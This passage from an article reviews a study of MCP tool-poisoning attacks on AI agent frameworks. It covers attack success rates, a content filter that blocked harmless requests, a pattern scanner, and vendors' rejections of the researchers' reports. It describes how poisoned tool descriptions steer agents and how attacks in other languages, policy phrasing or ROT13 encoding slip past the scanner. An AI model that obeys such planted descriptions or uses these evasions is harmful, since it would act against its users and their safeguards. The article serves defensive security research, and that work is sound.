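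Another 237 runs ended in errors, and the researchers excluded them from the rates. Of these, 68 were refusals with Claude Fable 5, 43 in CrewAI and 25 in Pydantic AI. The researchers attribute them to a content filter that blocked the request before the model produced anything. Fable 5's attack success rate stays at 0.4% if these refusals count as resistance and rises to 13.5% only if they count as successful attacks, which makes little sense. A blocked request is still a failure for the user, whose harmless question goes unanswered. The filter also complicates the researchers' claim that all the resistance came from the models, since it acted before the model responded.

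The most important limitation is probably that the attacks were fixed. The researchers based them on published techniques and used the same text for every model. Companies may have trained their newest models on similar attacks, and an attacker who tries several wordings on Fable 5 could do better than 0.4%. Each test also had only one user request, so an attacker could not build on earlier turns.

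The test did not include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or any Gemini model. The results for Anthropic's models suggest that newer models may do better, but those for Mistral's models are a reason not to assume it.

### What the code does, and what a scanner could do

Shaikh and Montaruli also read the source code of the 11 frameworks and found where each one passes on a server's description. None of the frameworks checked the text, and none let developers set a maximum length, list approved descriptions or compare a description with an earlier version.

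Some frameworks have features that look like protection against poisoned descriptions but serve another purpose. Agno can ask the user to confirm a call, but it doesn't examine the tool description that prompted the call. smolagents can run code in a sandbox, which limits the damage but leaves the hostile text in the prompt. Pydantic AI checks that a schema has the right structure, but a description can contain any text and still pass.

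To find out what a simple check would achieve, the researchers wrote a scanner that examines descriptions once, when a server connects. It uses fixed patterns and no language model. They tried it on their own 45 scenarios and on 125 harmless descriptions from ten public servers:

| Check | Scenarios caught | Harmless descriptions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wording typical of instructions | 20 of 45 | 6 of 125 |
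| Encoded text | 0 | 1 |
| More than 500 characters | 2 | 3 |
| Any of these | 20 (44.4%) | 9 (7.2%) |

All of the scanner's useful detections came from its check for instructions. The scanner missed attacks in other languages, attacks phrased as policies, and attacks outside the description, such as in tool results. The check for encoded text looked for common formats such as Base64, but the scenario used ROT13, which shifts each letter 13 places in the alphabet. An attacker who knew the scanner's rules could probably evade it.

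At a false alarm rate of 7.2% per description, the 58 tools in Anthropic's example of five servers would produce about four false alarms. Six of the nine harmless descriptions that the scanner flagged contained instructions to use another of the server's tools instead. Anthropic encourages developers to include this sort of guidance. Its advice to write very detailed descriptions also conflicts with a 500-character limit.

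### Five rejected reports

The researchers reported problems to four organisations before publishing. They sent LangChain two reports, and all five were rejected:

| Recipient | Problem reported | Reason for rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers of an MCP software kit | Tools that change after approval | The host should review tool calls |
| LangChain | Unverified data from servers | The library should pass on exactly what the server sends |
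| LangChain | Arguments for MCP tools that bypass schema checks | The library works as intended |
| Microsoft | Changes to tool schemas in AutoGen | AutoGen's documentation describes MCP servers as trusted |
| deepset, the maker of Haystack | Tool poisoning | Users should vet outside servers as they would any other API |

LangChain received two reports. The first was about the server's text, and LangChain replied, "This is not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". The second was about the model's arguments. If LangChain doesn't check them against the schema, a call that asks for `kelvin` can reach the weather company's server, which then has to reject it. Microsoft's reply was about AutoGen, a separate project from the community-run AG2 in the test. deepset rejected the report but agreed to explain the risk more clearly in its documentation.

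Shaikh and Montaruli call this a "structural accountability vacuum", in which every layer assigns responsibility to another. The replies are more consistent than that, since the MCP maintainers, Microsoft and deepset all place responsibility with the application or with whoever chooses its servers. The researchers interpret LangChain's position as leaving validation to model providers, but the sentences they quote don't mention model providers.

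### Who should check

There is a good case for leaving validation to the application. A framework cannot determine whether a server belongs to the developer's own company or to a stranger. Passing on the exact text also lets the application inspect what the server sent. If LangChain rejected descriptions by default with a scanner like the one above, it would block many legitimate tools and still let most of the attacks through.

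Microsoft's argument that the attacker must already control a trusted server is strongest for local servers. Hugging Face warns smolagents users that a local server always runs code on their machine. All the hostile servers in the test were local, so a real attacker who controlled one might have been able to read the planted file directly, without involving a model. A remote server has no such access, so a poisoned description may be its owner's only way to reach the user's files. The framework passes that description to the model just as it would a local server's.

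Calling servers trusted also doesn't match how people find them. The smolagents tutorial recommends the "hundreds of MCP servers" in two public directories and, a few lines later, tells readers to use only trusted sources. It doesn't explain how to tell which of those servers to trust.

Shaikh and Montaruli want MCP to label text as description or instruction, but a hostile server could choose the wrong label. Other checks don't require judging the text or trusting the server. A framework could pin definitions, keep two servers' tools apart when their names clash, or let the application decide what to do next.

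Developers can already build such checks. smolagents, for example, gives them the list of a server's tools before the agent starts, and they could compare hashes at that point with a few lines of code. But each developer has to think of adding one. LangChain had about 126 million downloads a month in May 2026, so even an optional check there could protect many applications whose developers have never heard of tool poisoning.
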